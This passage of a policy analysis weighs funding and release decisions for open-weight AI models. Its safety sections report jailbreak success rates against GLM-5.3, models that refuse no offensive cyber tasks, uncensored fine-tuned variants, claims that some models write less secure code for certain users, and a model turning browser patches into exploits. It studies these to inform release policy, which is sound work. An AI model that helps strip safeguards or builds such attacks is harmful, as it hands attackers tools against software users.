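| Serving for one year | 250 | About 83 trillion tokens at $3 per million |
| Left for a successor | 300 | A third of what it would probably cost |

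If the whole training budget went on compute, it would pay for about 131 million GPU-hours. If experiments used 82% of those, the final run would get 24 million, four times as many as Apertus used. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that is about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a little more than GPT-4 used. Expecting the model to be only six months behind the frontier is therefore optimistic, even with better methods.

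The serving figure uses Kimi K3's list price for input. Someone who uses 20,000 tokens a day uses 7.3 million a year, which costs about $22, so $250 million would serve roughly 11 million people. The real number would be lower because hosts usually charge more for output. The government could also leave serving to private hosts and pay only for schools, clinics or researchers who could not otherwise afford it.

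Keeping up is harder, because if frontier costs triple each year, the next model at the same distance from the frontier will cost $900 million, and only $300 million is left. Korea's plan suggests that even the first estimate may be low. With matching private money, Korea expects to spend about $7 billion to approach the best Chinese open models, though its chips will last for several generations of models. At Korea's cost of about $290,000 per chip, the entire test budget would buy around 3,500 chips, with nothing left for training data.

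A funder could instead spread the money over about twenty projects the size of Apertus. These would be less useful to people who want the most capable model, but they could cover more languages and give researchers a larger number of fully open models to study. If one developer failed, the other projects would continue.

### How much people gain from open models

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on price. Nagle and Yue matched daily prices and usage for models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 with test scores. They counted any model with public weights as open. Open models processed 21% of the tokens but earned 4% of the revenue. They scored about 90% as high as closed models on a test of graduate-level science, and their average price in the summer was $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed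 models.

Competition between hosts helps explain the gap. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five outlets offered Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price. Open models were also catching up faster. They took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on the science test in early 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

Nagle and Yue then asked why people didn't use open models more. They fitted this equation to data for July 2025:

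log(tokens) = a × log(price) + b × (test scores) + c × (open or closed) + remainder

The estimates of c ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1. Since e^(−1.0) is 0.37 and e^(−2.1) is 0.12, an open model received 63% to 88% less use than a closed one with the same price and scores. Some versions of the equation gave results too imprecise to rule out chance. The equation also doesn't show that openness itself puts users off, because it leaves out reliability, reputation, the work of switching and distrust of foreign models.

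Finally, they simulated moving all of a closed model's use to an open model whenever the open one was both cheaper and better on a test. In the simulation, spending on OpenRouter fell by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%. Applied to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion, the median gives savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

That figure is an upper estimate of what a funder could hope for. OpenRouter handled at most about 1% of the market, and its users had chosen a service that makes switching easy. The simulation ignores differences between models that the test scores miss, and most of the savings would come out of closed developers' revenue, some of which pays for training new models. Nagle and Yue also ran the simulation in reverse, moving users of open models to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. This raised spending by only $350 million to $1.23 billion, which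 is a better guide to what open models were actually saving people in 2025. But the study leaves out chatbots, models that people run privately, and the value of open weights for fine-tuning and research.

Use has changed a great deal since then. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models now account for 69% of OpenRouter tokens where the model is named. Developers, at least those who can switch easily, may therefore have captured much of the unrealized savings that Nagle and Yue found. Most of these gains come from models that no Western government paid for, so a new public model would save money only if people preferred it to the ones they already have.

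### Starting from foreign weights

Many national projects adapt someone else's model, so they pay for adaptation (f in Korinek and Vipra's cost formula) but not for pre-training (F). Singapore's SEA-LION project, for example, adapted Apertus and other models to Southeast Asian languages. Its team chose Apertus partly because they could check exactly what data it was trained on.

The strongest open-weight models to build on are usually Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable. It also cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills.

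A Chinese company cannot switch off weights that a ministry has already downloaded, as it could a cloud service. But it can stop publishing new versions or tighten the licence for them, and the ministry's adapted model would then fall behind within months. Users also inherit the original developer's choices. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than American ones, and says that several write less secure code for some users than for others.

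Fine-tuning may not remove such faults, and their source is hard to find without the training data. A government can limit its dependence by keeping its own data and tests in a form that works with any model, and by adapting at least two models from different countries. A fully open model such as Apertus would be a useful fallback even if it were weaker.

### Do private releases make public money unnecessary?

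American and European companies also released large models late in 2026. The Next Web reported in October that the French company Mistral had published its biggest model (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models.

Companies have their own reasons to give model weights away. Amazon, for instance, rents out the machines that run them. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used data on models in the Hugging Face repository to estimate what openness costs a developer and what it brings in. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so companies must be releasing models mainly for longer-term reasons. A company that changes its strategy could therefore stop releasing models without losing much in the short run.

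Chinese releases could be just as temporary. Artzi suggests in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Chinese industrial policy probably funds some of them, though outsiders can't tell how much. If Chinese developers also train on the outputs of American models (distillation), customers of closed models are indirectly paying for part of the open ones.

Private companies already release the weights of general-purpose models, which is a strong reason not to spend public money on another model that offers only its weights. As with Georgia's data centres, public money adds only what companies would not have supplied anyway. Companies have less reason to publish their training data, cover languages with few paying customers, or promise updates for ten years. The test budget would probably achieve more if spent on these, with some held back in case the private releases stop.

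### The July 2026 open letter

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic still had not signed by 2 August. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says that the letter had 235 signers by then and that Microsoft guided it.

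Microsoft's signed statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights lower prices, let customers keep control of their data and give defenders the tools attackers already have. It accepts that nobody can recall a released model and that altered versions are hard to trace. It asks the government to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". It also defends distillation as a normal technique but accepts action against unlawful copying.

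Most signers of the letter would profit if the government agreed. Nvidia sells chips to new hosts. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out data centres, and smaller hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI need open models to serve. Uber, Spotify and DoorDash may want cheaper AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two laboratories as sharing a position.

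Anthropic sells only closed models, so its refusal to sign also fits its interests. Amodei objects that a developer can't revoke or update public weights, a point the signers largely concede. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of opposing a ban while supporting rules that would remove what makes open models useful. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, notes that Anthropic made an argument like the signers' in June, when Washington withdrew the company's Fable 5 model. Commercial interest explains nearly every name on the list, as well as Anthropic's, the one large absence, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of whether open weights are safe.

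### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes a way to get American open-weight models without public funding. Frontier laboratories want a "safe harbor" from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security threats without being sued for collusion. The proposal would require any laboratory that used this protection to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around future American releases, and competition between hosts would push prices towards the cost of compute.

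Laboratories will accept an antitrust exemption in return for open weights only if the exemption is worth more to them than the sales they lose. If scheduled releases reduced Anthropic's $30 billion in annualised revenue by 2%, the company would lose $600 million a year. Legal opinion is divided on how much the exemption is worth. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. But Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that laboratories already have more freedom to work together than the debate suggests. If Miller is right, many laboratories would turn down the deal. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, which is a reason not to grant it even in return for open weights.

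The schedule is also a problem. If open models are already only four to seven months behind, a laboratory that releases its year-old model adds little except that the model is American. A three-month-old model would improve on existing open models, but it would compete with products the laboratory is still selling. The risk evaluation could also let a laboratory avoid a release, because one that didn't want to release a model would have little reason to make it pass.

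The trade also ties security cooperation to open releases, which a government may want separately. If the terms are too demanding, the laboratories may cooperate less on security and still publish nothing. A better version would allow narrow cooperation on theft and dangerous faults unconditionally, and require open releases only in return for broader protection. The law would have to define "capable" by a test score relative to the best open model at the time, and set a penalty for missing a release.

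*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes instead that the law require laboratories to publish small models that resemble their large ones. Laboratories would lose fewer sales than if they published the large models, and outside researchers would have something to study, but a business that needs a strong model would benefit little.

### Why weights and compute have to go together

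The United States already has public compute on a small scale. The National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies and companies contribute computing time, data and models, and researchers apply for a share. The pilot mostly shares out capacity that others own, so its size depends on what they offer. In 2025 the foundation invited proposals for an operations centre to make the resource permanent.

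Lovén argues that public compute and open weights can each fail without the other. If weights are open but compute is private, people still need chips to inspect a model, so the owners of the chips decide who can. If compute is public but the models are closed, the body that runs the facility decides who may use them. Lovén adds that having only one can be worse than having neither, because powerful actors adapt to the one that exists and exploit the absence of the other.

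The argument is theoretical, and for ordinary use it is overstated. Seven hosts offered Kimi K3 on the day of its release, so a small business could choose among them without owning any chips. The argument is more convincing for research, because examining K3's internals takes about twenty H100s just to load the model, which cost about $400,000 a year. Repeating its training would cost far more.

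Public compute could remove much of that barrier. The $1 billion would rent about 10,000 H100-equivalents for five years, or 88 million GPU-hours a year. That is enough for eleven projects the size of Olmo 3 each year, including their experiments. Lovén suggests rules that link public compute to open models, for example by requiring anyone who trains a model on public compute to publish the weights.

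Such a rule doesn't settle who gets the chips. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and its community lead acknowledges that the allocation is disputed. Ai2 shares its results widely, but it also leads the project that runs the new cluster. A funder could reserve part of each facility for outside researchers, let a separate panel choose their projects, and publish waiting times and the largest project's share of the chips.

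## Choosing how widely to release a model

A developer can release a model narrowly at first and widen access later, but it can't narrow access again once outsiders have copied the weights.

### Six degrees of release

| Degree | Example | What the developer can monitor | What it can correct | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | A model still in testing | All use, if it keeps logs | The model and its filters | Everything |
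| Selected partners | Claude Mythos | Partners' prompts and answers, on agreed terms | The model and its filters | Access, for one partner or all |
| Public API | Claude Fable | The same, for a far larger number of users | The model and its filters | Access, for one user or all |
| Approved download | Meta's first LLaMA model | Only what recipients report | It can offer a new version, which recipients may not install | Permission, but not the copies |
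| Open weights | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 | Almost nothing | It can publish a new version | Nothing |
| Full release with data and code | Apertus, Olmo 3 | Almost nothing | The same, though outsiders can also trace faults to the data | Nothing |

The first three rows apply only when the model runs where the developer or a cooperative host can keep logs. Anthropic could not monitor the Pentagon's use of Claude through such logs.

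A developer loses the most control in moving from a public API to an approved download, because the weights then leave its machines. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights where anyone could download them. Özcan and colleagues suggest a safer option for research, a "sandbox" in which outsiders can experiment with a model without receiving its weights.

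### The limited release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

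About 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview at first, some of them through Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes a service in one American region, open only to customers on an allow-list, with priority for companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

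Anthropic reported that the bottleneck was now checking flaws, telling the right people about them and fixing them, rather than finding them. The programme reached 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected to need such tools. A private company was also deciding whose software got repaired first, which concentrated power even if it chose well.

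Anthropic now offers one underlying model in two versions, the public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Mythos is available only to vetted security teams and life scientists, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. The safeguards seem to make little difference to ordinary users, since Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%.

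Access to a hosted model can also end suddenly. When the US government withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, it also made Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos for some American organisations with the government's approval. A hosted model can therefore be withdrawn after release, but this also cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong.

### Five steps to a decision

A developer, or a government that is paying for a model, can choose a degree of release in five steps.

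1. Test what the model can do in areas where misuse could cause serious harm, mainly cyberattacks and biology. The testers should turn off any outside filters and give the model enough time to show its full ability.
2. Test it again after a skilled team has tried to remove its safeguards and train it to be more dangerous. This matters most if the weights will leave the developer, but a thief could modify stolen weights too.
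3. Compare the results with models that people can already download. The difference is the marginal risk.
4. Estimate how long defenders need to prepare, and how soon another developer is likely to publish an equally capable model.
5. Choose the widest degree that the evidence supports, and set a date to review it.

Some of these steps have much better evidence than others. Government institutes now measure capabilities in detail, but few developers publish tests of modified models, and nobody has a good estimate of how long defenders need.

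### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models matters because it gives defenders advance warning. If an open-weight model will match today's best closed model in six months, defenders with access to the closed model have about six months to fix the flaws they find with it.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap in cyber skills between open-weight models and the frontier as of July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or working out how a program operates. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst with little security experience to ones suited to an expert with over ten years of it. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6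 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

AISI also asked the models to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The estimate of four to seven months is based on these two results. It was six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI considers the network test weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than poor hacking. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The open models were cheaper. One full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for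 the price of one with Claude, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, reached similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber skills level with Opus 4.6, about four months behind, and its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, about six months behind. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of its target, but the leading models did so for an average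 of 20 flaws.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared general ability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This estimate is imprecise. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, but its range of 148.4 to 159.3 includes the central estimates for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

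The size of the gap also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025, but about seven months on a 2026 test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026) estimates that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the cyber skills of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

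Tests with public questions probably understate the gap between open and closed models, because developers can train on those questions or similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's results show the same pattern. On a public mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%, but on CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus scored 60.7%. Release decisions should therefore rely on private tests where they exist.

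AISI's latest results suggest that the gap between restricted and open models has stayed about the same while open models have become much more capable, so defenders get about as much warning as before, but of more dangerous capabilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that a model whose weights were released in November matched a restricted model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network.

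It is hard to say exactly how long Anthropic's limited release kept Mythos's abilities out of general circulation. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), written for Anthropic, says that comparable models have "now arrived" with GLM-5.3, less than five months after Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI's index suggests that GLM-5.3 only matched closed models from January or February, before Mythos. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in making Z.ai's open models look dangerous. AISI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence, and it puts the arrival of comparable models in November, about seven months after Mythos Preview was announced.

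### Whether safeguards survive modification

Many open-weight models barely resist misuse even before anyone modifies them. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in their tests. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

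How often GLM-5.2 refuses harmful requests depends on how testers word them. CAISI found that it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers used well-known tricks to get around its refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in developing attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. These findings are consistent if the model refuses mainly when the wording sounds malicious.

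GLM-5.3 did not do much better after two extra weeks of safety work. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The comparison comes from a competitor, but it is consistent with the government tests of other Chinese models.

Modifying an open-weight model can make it easier to misuse. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the safeguards removed, so its results show only how easily people can misuse the model through requests alone. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) found thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face, including hundreds based on gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for ordinary work, and standard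 tests often miss the damage.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks, to measure the worst version an outsider was likely to produce. It concluded that this version was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. This is the right kind of test, although OpenAI ran it on its own model and set the rules itself. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

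Even a careful test can become outdated, because people can add abilities to a model as well as remove its safeguards. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from post-training. Its score on one test of turning software flaws into working attacks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Anyone with enough compute and skill could have tried something similar with GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. Z.ai wrote that cyber skills developed "faster than we expected", although Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities.

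Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive such changes. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance, trains a model so that later fine-tuning has less effect on its refusals. Another, unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two published defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and found that small changes in how the attack was run could defeat them. Özcan and colleagues call these methods promising but early-stage.

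Filtering the training data has produced stronger results. A model cannot provide information it never learned, and anyone who wants it to have that information must teach it from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats from the data. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much as earlier defences could withstand, and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests.

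Filtering still has important limits. The filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could get round the filter. The experiment also used models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and larger ones may be able to infer more of the missing information. Filtering is probably least useful against cyberattacks, because they require skills close to those of ordinary programming. GLM-5.3 gained most of its hacking ability after pre-training, when a filter on the original data would have had no effect.

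A developer should therefore assume that people can remove the refusals of any model it releases openly, and treat data filtering as real but partial protection in biology. The decision to release a model openly should depend much more on what the model can do than on what its developer has trained it to refuse.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Releasing a dangerous model may not make the world much more dangerous, because people may already have other ways to do the same harm. In early 2024, many arguments about open models ignored this. For example, researchers would show that a model could describe how to make a pathogen, but not check whether people could find the same information with a search engine.

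*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to assess claims that open models increase a risk. Anyone making such a claim should identify the threat, the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. They should then show how much risk open models add, consider how easily society can defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies and found too little evidence to estimate how much open models add to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

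That finding reflects the evidence available in 2024. The government tests now measure what Kapoor and colleagues found missing, at least for cyber skills, and people have begun to use open models in attacks. In August 2026, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But the framework is still the right way to assess what a single release changes.

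The weakness of comparing each model with the best one already available is that each release becomes the baseline for the next. If every release raises the risk by 10% and every developer considers 10% acceptable, ten releases multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, although nobody approved an increase that large. Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss partly for this reason.

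The same thing happened with real models in the summer of 2026. On the test in Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in June. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July, scored 32.2%, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in late August. Moonshot could fairly have called its contribution of about 8 points modest, but the best score among these three open models more than doubled in about ten weeks.

A government could track this growth with a fixed baseline by choosing a date, such as January 2026, and comparing every new model with what people could download then. But a fixed baseline is a poor guide for a single developer, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is already public. It makes more sense for developers to use the moving baseline for their own decisions, and for governments to use the fixed one to decide when the total has grown enough to need a common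 response.

### Release now or wait?

A developer's model might be six months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills, as Epoch AI estimated GLM-5.3 was. If the frontier model of six months ago revealed 10,000 serious flaws, about as many as the Mythos partners had found by June, and defenders have since fixed 300 a week, then after 26 weeks they have fixed 7,800 and 2,200 remain. The 300 is invented, because no good estimate exists.

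Publishing the weights gives attackers a tool to find the remaining flaws. It also helps defenders who had no access to the closed model, so suppose the number of fixes then doubles to 600 a week. We can measure the danger in flaw-weeks, where one flaw-week is one unfixed flaw for one week while attackers have the model. If N flaws remain at release and defenders fix r a week, the number of flaws falls in a straight line to zero over N / r weeks, so

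exposure = N² / (2r)

The last column assumes that another developer publishes an equally capable model after four weeks.

| Delay | Flaws left at release | Exposure, no rival | Exposure, rival after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200 | 4,033 | 4,033 |
| Two weeks | 1,600 | 2,133 | 2,133 |
| Four weeks | 1,000 | 833 | 833 |
| Eight weeks | 0 | 0 | 833 |

A two-week delay cuts the exposure by almost half, and a four-week delay cuts it by about four-fifths. Waiting longer is worthwhile only if no rival publishes an equivalent model first. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so if a developer's model is six months behind, others may well be about to release its equivalent. That developer gains most from a short, fixed delay and has little reason to hold the model back for a year.

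The result depends heavily on how fast defenders work. If they fixed only 100 flaws a week before the release and 200 after it, 7,400 would remain after 26 weeks, and a four-week delay would reduce the exposure by only about 10%. In that case, spending money to speed up repairs would do more good than delaying the release.

A finished fix also takes time to reach users. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Software makers can shorten this delay, which protects users however widely AI developers release their models.

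Z.ai delayed the wider release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and first gave access to selected security partners in a controlled environment. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable security models and have set no end date for the requirement. The delay gave Z.ai's partners time to fix some flaws but, judging by Anthropic's tests, was too short to make the safeguards strong.

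In biology, unlike in the example, a delay of a few weeks would gain almost nothing. The human body has no equivalent of a software update, and measures such as better screening of DNA orders or new vaccines can take years. The developer therefore has to decide whether to publish the weights at all.

### What outsiders gain

Open weights let people study a model without asking its developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on its own servers. CAISI and AISI examined Kimi K3 before its weights were public, and could run only a selection of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted it. For the American models, the testers used versions that ordinary researchers cannot get, with the outer safeguards turned off. AISI also relies on open weights for some of its safety research.

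Defenders benefit too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical, including some in the Linux operating system. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects. Small projects and foreign companies that were not among Anthropic's 200 partners could use such a model immediately.

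But many of these benefits do not require an open release. Z.ai could have scanned open-source code itself without publishing the weights, and Anthropic's partners found over 10,000 flaws with a closed model. Approved researchers could do much of the remaining work in a sandbox. Openness matters most for people whom no developer would approve, such as critics of the company or researchers in sanctioned countries, and for users who need a model that nobody can take away.

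Wrongly restricting a model is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing it. A developer that restricts a model and later finds it harmless can publish the weights then, with the public having lost a few months of use. But if a published model proves dangerous, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. For example, by 6 September, barely a week after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Hugging Face had counted 410,074 downloads of the model over the past month, and other users had published 37 compressed versions.

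This inequality justifies waiting when the evidence is poor and a delay could improve it, but not keeping every model closed. Most models add little to what people can already download, and releasing them brings lower prices and more choice right away.

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose to make these decisions more consistent by tying the degree of release to demonstrated safety. Public institutes would set risk thresholds and publish the methods for testing against them. Most models would stay fully open. A model above a threshold could still go to verified researchers if it had a clear scientific benefit, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical records. Some models might never be safe enough for any tier of open release.

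The comparison with medical records is imperfect because a leaked medical database harms the people in it, while a leaked model could give the thief a tool to use against everyone else. An approved download is only as secure as its least careful recipient, as Meta found with LLaMA, so a sandbox seems a better choice for the most dangerous models.

Agreeing on the thresholds is also hard. Özcan and colleagues compare two recent reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies examined specialised design tools and found that they could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own, while RAND warned that general-purpose models were quickly approaching expert level. Both accepted that building such a weapon still takes considerable expertise, but they implied very different levels of urgency. Institutes would need specialists in each field to agree on what counts as a dangerous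 result before a developer has a model waiting for release.

Developers in different countries would also have to follow the same rules. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The same month DeepSeek published an update of its R1 model, which Özcan and colleagues describe as more capable. Epoch AI's index gives the two similar scores, 143.4 for Opus and 142.2 for R1, though the index does not measure knowledge of weapons. Still, Anthropic restricted its model for safety reasons, while DeepSeek gave away one of similar general ability with few constraints. If only careful developers adopted tiers, the tiers would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most.

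Those months are useful if someone plans how to use them. The developer of a model like the one in the worked example could give it to selected defenders for four weeks and announce the review date in advance. It could publish the weights sooner if a rival released an equally capable model, and later if the number of unfixed flaws was not falling. Signs that API access is too wide include repeated bans of the same users under new names and attacks that investigators trace to the model. Access is probably too narrow if defenders wait months for approval, or if outside researchers turn to a weaker model because they can't get the one most people use.

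## What a standard for distributing weights should contain

A developer that publishes a model has to choose what goes into the download. A standard for releases would cover the contents of the package, the licence, documentation, test results, the file format, proof of origin and later corrections. Users may have no right to run a model without a licence, and they need proof of origin to tell the developer's file from an attacker's altered copy.

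### What the package includes

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI is a pass-or-fail test. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts releases into three classes, from Class III (the least complete) to Class I (the most complete), according to which of 17 components the developer publishes.

| Component | Open Source Initiative | Class III, Open Model | Class II, Open Tooling | Class I, Open Science |
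|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and model architecture | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Training code | Required | No | Required | Required |
| Code for preparing the data | Required | No | No | Required |
| Training data | Full description, with sources | Summary | Summary | The datasets themselves |
| Test results and model card | No | Required | Required | Required |
| Copies saved during training | Optional | Optional | Optional | Required |

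A model can meet either standard and fail the other. A Class III release without training code fails the Initiative's definition. A model trained on confidential medical records could pass the definition if its developer described the records fully, but it could never reach Class I. The definition doesn't require test results, which a hospital choosing a model may need more than the training code.

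Kimi K3 fails both standards because of its licence. The Open Source Initiative requires that anyone be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, but Moonshot requires a separate agreement from larger businesses that sell access to models. White and colleagues don't count a component as open if its licence has such a restriction. All three of their classes require open weights, so K3 doesn't qualify for any of them, even though anyone can download it.

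If Moonshot deleted that clause, K3 could qualify for Class III as long as its documentation was complete and openly licensed. To meet the Initiative's definition, Moonshot would also have to publish the training code and a full account of the data. Apertus, whose developers publish weights, data and code, is much closer to Class I.

A model that fails these standards can still be useful. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supports calls for more American open models, including ones that are only open-weight.

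### Must developers disclose the training data?

The Initiative's own texts differ slightly on training data. Its explanation of the definition requires all training data that can legally be shared. The definition itself requires a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, plus lists of the data that others can download or buy.

People who want full disclosure compare training data to a program's source code. Data largely determines what a model learns, so a user who can't see it can't check whether it contained test questions, private information or text an attacker had planted. All Things Open, an open-source publication, replies that the comparison is imperfect, because source code gives explicit instructions while data influences a model through patterns. Users can also change a model by fine-tuning its weights without the original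 data. Developers often have no right to republish medical records or copyrighted books, so requiring all raw data would exclude some models however open their developers were.

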